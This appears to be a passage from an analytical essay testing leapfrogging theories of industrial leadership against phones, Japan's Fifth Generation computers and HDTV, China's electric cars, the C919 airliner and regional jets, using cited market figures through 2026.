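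Some of the conditions in the leapfrogging model fit this case better than they fit 1998. The first iPhone was expensive and lacked the 3G connection that many Nokia phones already had, so an experienced manufacturer could reasonably have thought it inferior. The later gains were enormous. Much of what Nokia knew about making durable, cheap phones with long battery life mattered less once customers chose phones for their software.

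The wage condition again fits badly. Apple's home country, the United States, was richer than Finland. Korean wages were still below Finnish ones in 2012, but South Korea was by then a high-income country, and a forecaster who applied the model literally would have looked for the next leader in China or India. Wages in a company's home country also mattered much less than before. Nokia had factories in China, India and Hungary, and Apple's suppliers assembled the iPhone in China. When production can move, as Vernon had described, a leader in a rich country can also hire cheap labour, which largely closes the wage gap the model depends on.

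The model's assumption that knowledge stays within a country also fits this case poorly. Samsung's operating system, Android, came from California, as did Android's most successful rival. Samsung needed to be able to turn Android into a wide range of phones quickly, and it already could because it was one of the largest phone makers in the world. Its experience carried over to the new technology, which in the model should protect the existing leader.

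Adopting Android early didn't determine which firm would lead either. Lee and Malerba call Samsung the first phone maker to adopt Android, but the Taiwanese company HTC began selling an Android phone in 2008, before Samsung did, and never came close to leading the industry. A forecaster in 2009 who was sure that Android would win would still have had to choose among Samsung, HTC, LG, Sony Ericsson and Motorola.

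Theories about companies explain Nokia's slowness better than theories about countries. *Catching-up during technological windows of opportunity* (Giachetti and Mensah, 2023) gives two reasons, drawn from earlier research, why leading firms respond slowly. Their managers focus mostly on the products they know and become overconfident in them. They are also reluctant to launch products that would take sales from their existing ones. Both reasons seem plausible for Nokia, and for Motorola before it, but they also apply to companies that adapted in time.

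Giachetti and Mensah also report findings that a forecaster could use more easily. They studied 31 phone makers in India from 2003 to 2020 and treated basic phones and smartphones as separate markets, because the two existed side by side for years and a firm could lead in one and be weak in the other. A challenger's chance of closing the gap with the leader in one market depended on whether that leader also led in the other, how much of the challenger's own business was in the market where it was trying to catch up, and how large that market was relative to the other. They argue that a company leading in both markets is more easily distracted from a change in either.

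Sales figures show all three at the time, whereas identifying an "incumbent trap" requires judging whether the leader is making a mistake. But the study covers one country, and it concerns gaps in market share, which can narrow substantially without a change of leader.

The phone cases support a limited forecast. In 2007, someone familiar with leapfrogging theory could have given Nokia a higher chance than usual of losing its place, because a new kind of phone had appeared and Nokia's software was badly suited to it. This would have been useful because the persistence forecast was about to fail. But the theory gave no good way to predict that Samsung would take Nokia's place, and its most distinctive condition would have led the forecaster to the wrong countries.

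### The phone market in 2026

Samsung was still the largest maker in the third quarter of 2026, fourteen years after it passed Nokia. This ranking comes from estimates by the research firm Omdia, reported in Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3*.

| Maker | Home country | Phones shipped (millions) | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | South Korea | 57.8 | −5% |
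| Apple | United States | 56.5 | 0% |
| Xiaomi | China | 30.7 | −29% |
| OPPO | China | 23.4 | −39% |
| vivo | China | 19.3 | −33% |
| All makers | | 254.7 | −20% |

Samsung's lead over Apple is tiny, and by some counts Apple shipped more phones over the whole of 2023. Apple also sells few cheap phones, so a ranking by revenue would look different from one by units. An Omdia analyst similarly warns in *삼성전자, 3분기 스마트폰 점유율 23%…불황 속 판매 방어* (박, 2026) that manufacturers are making different choices among volume, revenue and profit, and that market share can't describe the whole situation.

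Counting by country changes the order again. The three Chinese companies together shipped 73.4 million phones, well ahead of Samsung or Apple, and the table leaves out smaller Chinese makers. Lee and Malerba describe the 2012 change as a shift in the lead from Finland to South Korea. By phones shipped, the lead has since passed to China, although no Chinese company ranks first or second.

China's rise fits the wage condition better than any other part of the phone industry's history, since its companies entered from a country with much lower wages than Korea or the United States. But it doesn't fit the rest of the model, in which newcomers adopt a new technology that the leader ignored. Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo used Android, as Samsung already did, and competed largely on price, which is closer to skipping stages than to creating a path. A forecaster with a simple theory of low costs would have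 expected their rise.

The latest figures count against the idea that slumps favour challengers. A shortage of memory chips has raised phone prices, and third-quarter shipments were the lowest for a third quarter since 2013. Omdia's percentages imply that the three Chinese challengers shipped roughly 110 million phones a year earlier and have since lost about a third of that volume. 박 reports that Samsung and Apple raised their combined share by about eight percentage points to 45%.

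This is consistent with what happened in steel, where the slump made a new plant cheaper for POSCO. The slump in phones came from higher component prices, which hurt companies that sell cheap phones at thin margins. A forecaster would need to know why a market is shrinking before predicting whom that will help.

### A simulation with five outcomes

Landini and colleagues turned Lee and Malerba's framework into a computer simulation based on the history of phones and semiconductors. Economists call this a "history-friendly" model because its builders design it to reproduce the main events of a real industry, then change its settings to see what else could have happened. In the basic version, two new technologies arrive, and the lead passes from one country to a second and then to a third.

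They varied how disruptive the new technology is, how locked in the old leaders are to their existing technology, how capable those leaders are at the start, and how the possibilities for improvement are laid out (the "technological landscape"). Lee and Malerba describe the five outcomes and what produces each.

| Outcome | What produces it in the simulation |
|---|---|
| The latecomer takes the lead | A disruptive technology, slow incumbents and quick latecomers |
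| The latecomer gains ground, then stalls | A smaller disruption, too small to give it momentum |
| The old leader keeps its place | Less lock-in, so the leader responds promptly |
| The old leader returns | More capable firms in its country and stronger national support for innovation |
| Old and new leaders share the market | Smaller disruptions and diminishing returns to investment in technology |

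Much of this is predictable, but the finding about returns to investment is more surprising. Returns are increasing when each extra sum spent on technology brings more progress than the last. Increasing returns might seem to protect the leader, which usually has the most to spend, much as size protects the largest firms in Klepper's account of tyres and televisions.

Landini and colleagues found instead that increasing returns make an industry leader more likely to lose its position when a new technology arrives. This is probably because increasing returns favor whoever is ahead in the new technology, and a leader that hesitates falls behind. Latecomers to the industry that commit early to the new technology improve faster and faster, and by the time the old leader reacts, it can't catch up. With diminishing returns, the first firms into the new technology soon slow down, and the old leader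 can draw level. Increasing returns therefore seem to strengthen a leader while the technology stays the same but endanger it when the technology changes, at least if the leader is slow to respond.

This is a useful correction to the common view that heavy investment makes a lead safe, but it comes from a simulation whose builders already knew which changes of leader it had to reproduce. The leader's degree of lock-in matters most for telling the first outcome from the third, but this was very hard to observe at Nokia in 2007, when the company was highly profitable and had adapted to every earlier change.

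It is still unclear which outcome the mobile phone industry fits. If Samsung is counted as Nokia's successor, the lead passed to a latecomer. If Apple is, the lead returned to the United States, which had held it before Nokia. If both are, an old and a new leader share the market. Testing the simulation would require choosing a measure of leadership, setting the simulation's parameters from evidence available before 2007, and then counting how often Nokia lost first place in the simulated runs.

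## Japan's Fifth Generation computers and analogue high-definition television

Lee and Malerba's six sectors include no failed attempts at overtaking, so they show little about how often such attempts succeed. Japan made two expensive attempts in the 1980s, in computing and high-definition television (HDTV). Neither put Japan in front, although well-informed people had predicted that both would.

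### A computer built to reason

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. MITI distinguished earlier generations of computers by their components, from vacuum tubes to densely packed chips. The fifth would have a different design, with many processors working at once to draw conclusions from stored knowledge. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993), relaying the official summary, gives the target as a prototype with a thousand processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second.

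MITI planned to build the whole system on logic programming, in which the programmer writes facts and rules and leaves the machine to search for the answer. For example, if a computer stores the facts that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carla's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can infer that Ann is Carla's grandparent when a user asks. MITI planned to start with a European language called Prolog. American AI researchers mostly used another language, LISP.

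MITI also had non-technical reasons for the project. Carl Hewitt, an American critic of logic programming, writes in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) that the ministry wanted to answer the charge that Japan only copied, and that it hoped to leapfrog the United States with a method developed mainly elsewhere. The official summary describes the aim more modestly, as a move from catching up towards contributing to world science.

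Logic programming seemed to suit parallel machines because different processors could check different rules at the same time. But Prolog tries its rules one after another and goes back when one fails, so the researchers switched to a new language, KL1, which commits to the first rule whose conditions hold and drops the rest. This made the work easier to divide among processors but removed Prolog's automatic search through the alternatives.

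The Japanese government spent about 8 billion yen on the first three years of the Fifth Generation project, 22 billion on the next four and 21 billion on the three after that. It then added an eleventh year to evaluate and improve the system. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million.

### The forecast of 1983

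Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of AI at Stanford University, and the writer Pamela McCorduck made the best-known forecast in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. According to *The great race*, a review in The Christian Science Monitor that August, they expected the new machines to change everyday work as much as the Industrial Revolution had, and thought the country that introduced them first could become the world's leading economic and strategic power. They estimated that the United States was two to three years ahead in the necessary technology, but warned that "we are squandering our lead at the rate of one day per day". Taken literally, this meant Japan would catch up by about 1986.

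The forecast was better than many because it named a country, a technology and a rough date, but it was also conditional. Feigenbaum and McCorduck thought American research was strong and that the problem was the country's dislike of group projects and of government involvement in business. They wanted a national laboratory for the new technology. If America had built one and stayed ahead, they could have said their warning had worked.

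The British computer scientist Philip Treleaven recalls in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (1992) that official delegations to the project's 1981 launch conference concluded that Japan had a fundamentally better way of organising industrial research and could become the world leader in computer products. The European Commission responded with the ESPRIT research programme, and Britain ran its own, the Alvey Programme, from 1984 to 1990.

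American companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The Defense Department began a large programme on intelligent systems, including self-steering tanks, partly to meet the Japanese challenge. This account comes from a June 1992 New York Times article reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

### What eleven years of work produced

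The project's researchers built five models of "parallel inference machine", the largest with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. In an *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Tärnlund, one of the outside experts who evaluated the project in 1992, put the machines' speed at about 100 million inferences a second, the bottom of the target range. He conceded that these might not be quite the same inferences as in the original plan.

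The machines also gained much of their speed from added processors, which was difficult at the time because processors often spend much of their time waiting for one another. The project's research institute, ICOT, reports that its theorem-proving program ran 220 times as fast on 256 processors as on one. The program later solved some open problems in algebra. Another program predicted possible judgments in criminal cases from legal rules and earlier decisions.

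None of this gave Japan the lead in computing. Tech Monitor reported when the project closed that most of the participating companies had built only single prototypes and put none into production. According to Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project*, a high-level committee appointed by MITI rated the research highly as science but thought it too far from what the market needed for companies to sell it within a few years. Another obstacle, Uchida writes, was that all the major software ran only on the project's own machines. The institute gave the software away and then spent two more years rewriting it for ordinary computers.

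The project therefore met its speed goal, which its engineers could plan for, but it didn't produce computers that reasoned about everyday problems as people do, because that depended on discoveries nobody could schedule. A forecaster who checked only the engineering milestones would have thought the project was on course until the end.

### Why ordinary processors caught up

American firms had already sold specialised computers designed to run LISP. They lost their market once good compilers, which translate code into a processor's own instructions, made LISP run as fast or nearly as fast on general-purpose computers. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, the British computer scientist Clark (1992) compared the Japanese project with these machines and thought its legacy would be its software. He also asked whether the project had needed to build five different parallel machines.

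Timing is part of the difficulty. Suppose a special processor can run logic programs four times as fast as the ordinary processors on sale when its designers begin. If it takes three years to build and ordinary processors double in speed every eighteen months, they will match it by the time it starts running. Bibel (1992) made essentially this argument in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, although he believed that specialised hardware did help with logic programs.

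Ordinary processors improved quickly because their makers, like the large tyre makers in Klepper's account, could spread the cost of each improvement over so many sales.

Warren pointed out in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that by 1992 ordinary processors had equalled or passed the project's single-user workstations. Uchida reports that the rewritten software soon ran KL1 at 3.7 million inferences a second on a commercial workstation from the American company DEC. The official summary implies about 0.2 million for one processor in the parallel machines, so the workstation was about eighteen times as fast as one of those processors. The two figures may come from different test programs, but even a much smaller gap would have left few reasons to buy the special machine.

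These explanations weaken the claim that Western governments defeated the Japanese challenge. Warren, Clark and Bibel all point to progress in commercial processors and compilers, which manufacturers had good reason to pursue whatever Japan did. The government programmes show that the supposedly complacent leaders reacted, but not that their reaction decided the outcome.

### The scientific defence

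Treleaven called the project a "major success", and he had a reasonable answer to the charge that it chose the wrong technology. He wrote that the planners had no alternative when they settled on logic, because neural networks, the method behind today's leading AI systems, were "a good seven years away". He also noted that replacing "logic" with "neural networks" in the 1982 plan would make it read almost like the plan for MITI's next computing programme. This defends the planners' judgment, but it doesn't defend the forecast that Japan would lead by backing one technology, since there were no good grounds for that forecast if nobody could yet know which technology would win.

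The project trained people. Uchida counts about 30 of its researchers who moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993, and the New York Times article credits it with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), a history of the language, concludes that it nurtured a generation of researchers in fields Japan had neglected. In *Report on FGCS Project*, the French computer scientist Gallaire was disappointed by how little practical use he saw but expected Japanese industry to draw heavily on these people's skills in parallel computing.

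The favourable verdicts of 1992 should be discounted somewhat. Uchida and Fuchi, who led the project, explain in their *Preface* to the evaluations that they asked for the opinions of foreign researchers who had collaborated with them. Ehud Shapiro, whose own work had influenced the project's choice of language, says in his *Report* (1992) that one speaker after another at the evaluation workshop praised the project and urged the two MITI officials present to extend the institute's life. He described the workshop as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the officials. The later history of Prolog is better evidence because nobody's funding depended on it, though it too concerns a language that the project promoted.

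### Japan's head start in television

Japan had a much stronger position in HDTV. Its public broadcaster, NHK, had begun research by 1968, according to Carbonara's *A Current History Of High Definition Television*. NHK's system, MUSE, digitally compressed a detailed picture to fit one satellite channel, then sent it as an analogue signal, a continuously varying wave. NHK began experimental broadcasts in 1989, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *LSIs for analog high-definition television (MUSE system)*. Between 1970 and early 1994, Japan spent well over $1 billion on HDTV, compared with about $400 million in Europe and $200 million in the United States, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan stumbles in high-tech TV race*.

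In the late 1980s many American executives and politicians expected Japan to dominate HDTV and to gain an advantage in chips and computers as a result, so they asked for federal help for American firms. The Congressional Budget Office examined three private forecasts of the HDTV market. It thought they were at the high end of likely sales, and that even the sales predicted by the most optimistic forecast would not affect other electronics industries in the way that supporters of federal help claimed. This was a sensible objection to the predicted size of the market, but it didn't challenge the assumption that Japan would dominate it.

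Japanese companies were already leading makers of television sets, but had not led in computing. A persistence forecast, which assumes that the current leader will stay ahead, would have correctly favoured the United States in computers in 1983. For HDTV in 1989, it would have wrongly favoured Japan, which had the most advanced system and much of the industry. Forecasters expected too much change in computing and too little in television.

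### The American switch to digital

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, invited proposals for a national HDTV standard. On 1 June 1990, four weeks before the deadline, General Instrument, a maker of cable television equipment, proposed an all-digital system (Flaherty 1994). A digital station would send numbers describing the picture, which the television would turn back into an image, whereas an analogue station sent a wave that varied with the picture.

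Other American teams soon followed. Four of the six systems the FCC scheduled for testing in 1991 and 1992 were digital, and one of the two analogue systems was a narrower-bandwidth version of MUSE. NHK later withdrew it, and in 1993 the remaining teams combined their work in a "Grand Alliance". By April 1997 the FCC had settled on a digital standard and ordered commercial stations in the ten largest markets to begin digital broadcasts by May 1999.

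The choice of an all-digital system surprised HDTV's supporters in Europe and Japan, according to a chapter by the political scientist Jeffrey Hart. Europe abandoned its own partly analogue system in June 1993. In February 1994 the Japanese telecommunications ministry announced that Japan would go digital too, and The Christian Science Monitor reported the decision as settled. But NHK and the manufacturers had $1.3 billion invested in the analogue system. *Emerging Digital Technology as a Window of Opportunity and Technological Leapfrogging* (Lee, Lim and Song, 2005) reports that they objected so fiercely that the official who had proposed the change withdrew it. Japan did not announce a plan for digital broadcasting from ground stations until 1998.

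Few viewers had a similar stake in MUSE. An undated university course page, *MUSE*, puts sales at about 30,000 receivers and 100,000 converters, in a country of more than 120 million people. This suggests that the broadcaster and manufacturers were mainly what locked Japan in, rather than households that already owned sets.

### How Korean firms gained

In 1988 a Japanese group used the Seoul Olympics to promote analogue HDTV to Koreans, hoping they would follow Japan as they had in the past. Korea initially planned around that system. Its government brought together companies, universities and research institutes for a five-year programme costing about $100 million, half of it private money. But by the spring of 1991, after General Instrument had demonstrated digital television, the programme's target had changed to digital sets for the American market.

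The Koreans still didn't know which American system would win, so they prepared for four. Samsung worked on the system from General Instrument and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, LG worked on the one from Zenith and AT&T, and Daewoo and Hyundai each took one of the other two. This cost more than backing a single system, but it meant that at least one Korean company would know the winning technology.

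Korean firms also had ways to learn from the Americans. Samsung opened a laboratory in New Jersey, and LG owned 15% of Zenith, which held important patents. The Korean firms' first working prototype, in October 1993, filled several cabinets. The government was ready to declare success and stop, but the companies persuaded it to pay for a second stage, in which they shrank the electronics onto a few chips. At an American trade show in January 1998, Samsung and LG showed televisions with digital tuners, while Japanese firms showed only "digital-ready" sets that needed a separate box.

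Lee and colleagues call this leapfrogging, and it fits the idea of creating a new path better than most cases do. It fits the wage-based model less well, because about 60% of the production process was the same as for analogue sets, so Japanese firms had plenty of experience that would have carried over. Their commitment to MUSE and their interest in other digital products seem to explain the delay better than a lack of skill does.

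The evidence that Korea had taken the lead was still thin when Lee and colleagues wrote. They relied partly on interviews with Samsung and LG staff, and LG ranked first in Britain in 1999 with sales of only 1,265 sets. Korea's digital television exports rose from $268 million in 2001 to $974 million in 2002, but many of these televisions had no digital tuner. Lee and colleagues thought it was too early to say that Korea had beaten Japan.

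American teams invented the core of the digital system and set the standard, but Korean firms gained much of the manufacturing, and LG owned all of Zenith by 2000. An American who predicted in 1989 that the United States would not regain television manufacturing would have been largely right, though wrong about which country would benefit.

### From earlier success to the next industry

Japan's success in memory chips made both forecasts more believable, and later predictions about China and AI used similar reasoning. But memory chip makers knew what they had to build, and a company could get ahead by making the next generation sooner and with fewer faults. In computing and HDTV, Japan had to decide what the next generation would be. Its record in chips was weak evidence that it would choose well, so the forecasters should have been less confident.

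The Korean programme shows that government backing was not in itself the mistake. It also relied on public money and fiercely competing companies, but it changed direction within a year of the digital demonstration and worked on several possible standards until the Americans had chosen one. The Fifth Generation planners had no such standard to wait for. They changed languages when Prolog proved unsuitable, but they kept logic programming and special machines, and by the time commercial processors had caught up, their software could run only on those machines.

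The New York Times article of June 1992 applied the lesson of the Fifth Generation project to HDTV, warning that HDTV might be Japan's next disappointment because some engineers believed that digital technology would make its analogue system obsolete. The warning came almost two years before the Japanese ministry tried to change course. It was based on what rival engineers were building, and it did not suggest that Korea would benefit.

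## Aircraft and electric cars: state plans to catch up

Japan remained behind in computing even though its Fifth Generation project met its main engineering target. China's electric car programme missed its first targets by a wide margin, yet the country is now far ahead in the industry. The Chinese government has also spent many years trying to build large airliners, with much less success. It announced its aims in both industries beforehand, so we can compare the plans with the results.

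### Why China chose electric cars

In 2000 Wan Gang, a Chinese engineer who had worked for Audi in Germany, persuaded China's cabinet, the State Council, to back electric cars. According to The Jakarta Post's *The world's leading electric-car visionary isn't Elon Musk* (2018), he argued that Chinese carmakers could never catch up with Japanese, American or German companies in conventional cars, but that with a new technology they would start on more equal terms and might take the lead. Electric cars would also reduce smog and the country's dependence on foreign oil.

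Foreign carmakers had spent decades refining engines and gearboxes, and a newcomer had to match that work before it could sell a comparable petrol car. An electric car has a motor and a battery instead, so much of this experience loses its value. Wan made this leapfrogging argument long before the result was known.

China had already tried to catch up in petrol cars through joint ventures. Foreign companies built cars there with Chinese partners, and the government hoped that the partners would acquire the foreign companies' technology. *Leapfrogging or Stalling Out?* (Howell, Lee and Heal, 2015) judges these attempts largely unsuccessful. By 2012 China made and sold more cars than any other country, but the State Council (国务院), in *节能与新能源汽车产业发展规划（2012―2020年）* (2012), still described its task as turning a big carmaking country into a strong one. The factories had moved to China but much of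 the ability to design a good car had stayed abroad, which is roughly what the product cycle implies.

Others also predicted that China would lead in electric cars. The American columnist Thomas Friedman told readers in 2010 that "you'll import your new electric car from China". KUNC's *China Steers Back to the Slow Lane* (2011), an article from Foreign Policy, describes the reasoning behind such forecasts: the Communist Party would order huge numbers of people to buy electric cars, Chinese factories would run at full capacity, and the factories' owners would learn faster than American, Japanese or South Korean rivals how to make the cars efficiently.

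The same article counted more than a dozen countries that were trying to dominate batteries and electric cars. Most had to fail, so a national plan to lead was weak evidence that a country would do so. *Leapfrogging to electric vehicles* (Wang and Kimble, 2011) also applied leapfrogging theory to China's car industry before the outcome was known, but it offered scenarios, which are harder to score than a forecast. Wan, by then minister of science and technology, was more definite about timing when he told state media in March 2010 that the strategic window for electric cars would last 10 to 20 years.

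### The targets and the results

The government began large-scale support for research in 2001, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), and in 2009 it launched a programme to put electric vehicles on the streets of selected cities. The targets below come from that period and from the national plans of 2012 and 2020. The later targets cover "new energy vehicles", mainly battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids.

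| Target | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Produce 500,000 electric vehicles, about 5% of all vehicle sales | 2011 | About 40,000 on the road in mid-2013 |
| Produce and sell 500,000 in total | 2015 | More than 450,000 |
| Produce and sell more than 5 million in total | 2020 | 4.92 million on the road at the end of 2020 |
| About 20% of new vehicle sales | 2025 | 54.8% in the first ten months of 2026 |

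China started from almost no electric car sales, though counts for 2011 differ. Gong (2012), in *Planned surge for electric vehicles*, reports sales of 8,159 all-electric cars that year, while Howell and colleagues counted 3,181 sales even with hybrids included. The Paulson Institute's *China's Uphill Battle to Promote Electric Vehicles* reports that only seven of the 25 pilot cities had reached their target of 1,000 vehicles by the end of 2012, and that Chinese buyers purchased just 17,600 hybrid and electric vehicles in 2013.

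Informed observers were therefore pessimistic in 2014. CFR's *China's Round Two Electric Cars* called the record "dismal" and cited a Chinese magazine's estimate that the country was about 480,000 vehicles short of its 2015 target. The Belfer Center's *Electric Vehicles in China*, a policy brief based on work by Howell and colleagues, said China was unlikely to meet the target. Sales then rose to 74,800 in 2014 and 331,100 in 2015. According to *我国新能源汽车“十二五”发展总结及“十三五”展望* (抄佩佩 and colleagues, 2016), the cumulative total had passed 450,000 by the end of 2015. By then China had also overtaken the United States as the largest market for these vehicles.

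Strictly, China missed the 2015 target by up to a tenth. It may have met the 2020 target, but the ICCT's *China's New Energy Vehicle Industrial Development Plan for 2021 to 2035* (2021) gives the number of vehicles on the road. The target was for total production and sales, which would also include any vehicles since scrapped.

Forecasters who agreed that China would make a lot of electric cars still badly misjudged when. After 2015 some insiders became too optimistic. 抄佩佩 and colleagues expected production and sales to pass a million in 2017, but the growth rate that The Jakarta Post gives for 2018 implies that China made about 790,000 in 2017. In 2020 the State Council set its target for 2025 too low, at about 20% of sales.

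The targets were also mostly for quantity, so meeting them would not have put China ahead of anyone. In 2012 the State Council aimed for internationally advanced technology and a group of fairly competitive companies. It hoped for two or three battery makers with an output of more than 10 gigawatt-hours (GWh). In the first ten months of 2026, the Chinese company CATL supplied 438.7 GWh of vehicle batteries, and each of the other six Chinese makers in the world's top ten supplied at least 29 GWh. China's 2017 AI plan also set targets with deadlines.

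### Subsidies, number plates and quotas

The central government offered up to 60,000 yuan (about $9,800) per vehicle, and some cities matched this. The subsidies were still not enough for most private buyers. In Shenzhen, where buyers could get both, an electric car from the local company BYD cost 170,000 to 180,000 yuan, twice the price of a similar Chinese petrol car. Public bodies therefore bought most of the early vehicles, accounting for 84% of the 27,432 that the pilot cities had put into use by the end of 2012.

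Number plate rules gave private buyers another reason to switch. Beijing exempted electric cars from its plate lottery, and Shanghai waived a plate fee of about 85,000 yuan, according to the HKS Student Review, a Harvard publication. Shanghai's waiver was worth more than the central government's subsidy, and its only cost to the city was the lost revenue. Such exemptions work only where a city already restricts car ownership. From 2019 the central government required every carmaker in China to meet production targets for battery-powered vehicles or buy credits from rivals.

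The HKS Student Review puts government spending at about 37 billion yuan ($5.8 billion) by mid-2015, mostly on purchase subsidies and tax relief. The government also protected domestic carmakers by excluding imported cars from the subsidies and requiring foreign companies to hand over technology if they wanted to sell electric models under their own brands. As a result, Chinese buyers could get neither the Chevrolet Volt nor the Nissan Leaf.

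Howell and colleagues thought this protection was holding China back. They recommended letting foreign technology in more freely, merging the country's many carmakers and concentrating on small, cheap vehicles. Their advice may have been a good way to get more electric cars on the road by 2015. But protection also reserved a growing market for Chinese companies while their products were still poor, which probably mattered more for who would lead later. The evidence doesn't show how those companies would have done without protection.

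### Chinese cars and batteries in 2026

China's share of the world's new energy passenger cars was 63.7% in the first ten months of 2026, according to Cui Dongshu of the China Passenger Car Association in 智通财经's *崔东树：2026年1-10月中国新能源乘用车世界份额达到63.7%* (2026). This national figure doesn't show how much of the business belonged to Chinese companies. Exports are better evidence that the industry can compete without a protected market. China exported 4.61 million new energy vehicles in those ten months, compared with 2.615 million in all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *NEVs gain further ground in China's auto market* (2026).

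The lead is even clearer in batteries. 储能世界's *全球EV电池市场* (2026) reports estimates by the research firm SNE Research for the same ten months. CATL had 38.4% of the world market by capacity and BYD had 15.6%. The seven Chinese companies in the top ten together had 73.6%, up 3.2 percentage points in a year, while the share of the three main Korean companies fell to 12%.

At home, however, China's retail car sales fell by more than 27% in October 2026 compared with a year earlier, the thirteenth monthly fall in a row, according to Yicai Global's *China's Car Sales Fall for 13th Straight Month in October* (2026). Sales of new energy vehicles fell 14%, but their share of sales reached a record because petrol car sales fell 45%.

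The state still supports exports through a tax rebate, which it will cut from 13% to 9% in April 2027. Cui argues that growth depends on supply chains and technology rather than tax incentives. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but the cut will help show whether he is right.

Wan's forecast therefore did well. He named a country and went against the persistence forecast for the car industry, and China took the lead in electric cars within the period he gave. But he oversaw much of the programme as minister, so he was partly predicting the success of his own work. An outside forecaster could not have counted on the government to persist through the failures of 2011 to 2013. As late as 2017, Lee and Malerba wrote only that leadership in cars as a whole might pass from Japan to Korea or China.

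### The C919 airliner

China's large airliner, the C919, has 158 to 192 seats and competes with the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. Its maker, COMAC, is a state-owned company founded in 2008. The first delivery was in December 2022 and the first commercial flight was in May 2023, according to Global Times' *C919's average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320's level* (2026). The table compares COMAC's early schedule and later delivery plans with the results. The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from the data provider Cirium, as reported in Gulf Times' *Chinese planemaker COMAC strikes domestic deals for 210 C919 jets* (2026).

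| Plan | Result |
|---|---|
| First flight in 2014 | May 2017 |
| First delivery in 2016 | December 2022 |
| 75 deliveries in 2025 | 16 |
| 33 deliveries in 2026, as expected by the three big state airlines | 12 by 7 December |

COMAC had delivered 43 C919s by the end of September 2026. The aircraft seems to work well enough in daily service, since each one averaged 3.2 flights a day in the first nine months of the year, compared with 3.7 for the A320. COMAC also has plenty of orders. On 7 December 2026, Chinese airlines and leasing companies signed for 210 more, which would take about 13 years to build at the 2025 rate.

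COMAC's difficulty is production. Like other manufacturers, it has had supply chain problems, but it also depends on foreign parts that governments can block. The C919's LEAP-1C engines come from CFM International, a French-American joint venture, and American export controls have limited the supply. CAPA's *What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* reports that COMAC's deliveries across all its models fell 35%. It adds that Chinese replacements for foreign parts would make COMAC less vulnerable to export controls but could make foreign airlines less willing to trust its aircraft.

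Few foreign airlines are buying COMAC's aircraft, which Western regulators have not certified. Its customers outside China are mostly smaller airlines in South-East Asia. The C919 made its first scheduled international passenger flight, from Beijing to Ulaanbaatar in Mongolia, only in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's homegrown C919 aircraft secures over 200 orders at Airshow China* (2026).

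COMAC expects China to take delivery of 7,300 single-aisle jets between 2026 and 2045, an average of 365 a year. COMAC delivered 16 in 2025, about 4% of that average. Boeing and Airbus each deliver hundreds of aircraft a year and are likely to supply most of the rest for some time. A prediction in 2008 that these two companies would still dominate in 2026 would have been correct.

Japan tried to enter the industry with a smaller aircraft. Mitsubishi launched a regional jet in 2008 and planned to deliver the first in 2013. Although it already made wings for Boeing, it struggled for years to get the aircraft certified and gave up in 2023 without delivering any.

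State plans may still work in aviation despite these failures. European governments backed Airbus from 1970, and it first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 33 years later. The C919 programme is only 18 years old. A forecast that China will eventually become a major airliner maker may still come true, but COMAC's announced schedules were badly wrong.

### Regional jets and pilots' contracts

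Leadership in smaller jets has changed hands twice. Bombardier of Canada overtook the European makers British Aerospace and Fokker in 1995, and Embraer of Brazil took the lead in deliveries in 2005, according to *Preconditions, windows of opportunity and innovation strategies* (Vertesy, 2017).

According to an earlier version of the study, Vertesy's *Successive leadership changes in the regional jet industry* (2014), Bombardier benefited from more efficient engines, cheap oil, freer competition between airlines and "scope clauses". Scope clauses are terms in large American airlines' contracts with their pilots that limit the number and size of jets the airlines' regional partners may fly. Together these conditions created a market for jets with about 50 seats. Bombardier was the first to respond, with an aircraft adapted from a business jet.

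Then oil became more expensive and airlines' pilot contracts began to allow larger regional jets, so demand moved to aircraft with 70 to 120 seats. Embraer designed a new family of jets for that market. Bombardier had stretched its 50-seat jet into larger versions, as AirInsight describes, and it eventually left commercial aviation.

Lee and Malerba's framework can describe all this afterwards as a series of windows of opportunity in demand, technology and regulation. To forecast it, someone in 1990 would have had to predict the price of oil and the outcome of negotiations between American airlines and their pilots. No stage model includes either. Even a correct forecast of oil prices in 1995 would not have been enough, because an aircraft takes years to develop and must then sell for many more. Vertesy finds that a successful aircraft needed favourable demand during both development and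 production.

For the same reason, it is unfair to call the old leaders complacent. Vertesy's published article concludes that they chose small improvements rationally, given the long development times, the investment they could not recover and the unpredictable price of oil. A company that launched a new 100-seat jet at the wrong time could have lost a great deal of money.

### Why cars and airliners turned out differently

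Electric cars made much of the old leaders' work on engines less valuable, but the C919 doesn't make Boeing's and Airbus's experience obsolete, because it is a conventional jet with engines from a supplier they also use. COMAC has to become as good as they are at the same task, which China had failed to do in petrol cars. Anyone applying Wan's reasoning could have seen this difference beforehand.

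However, the new drivetrain was not enough to put China ahead. In 2014 Howell and colleagues wrote that companies in Japan, Germany and the United States owned the best electric car technology. These companies already led in conventional cars, and they kept their knowledge of bodies, brakes and assembly. A forecaster who relied only on the change of technology would have had no reason to pick China over Japan.

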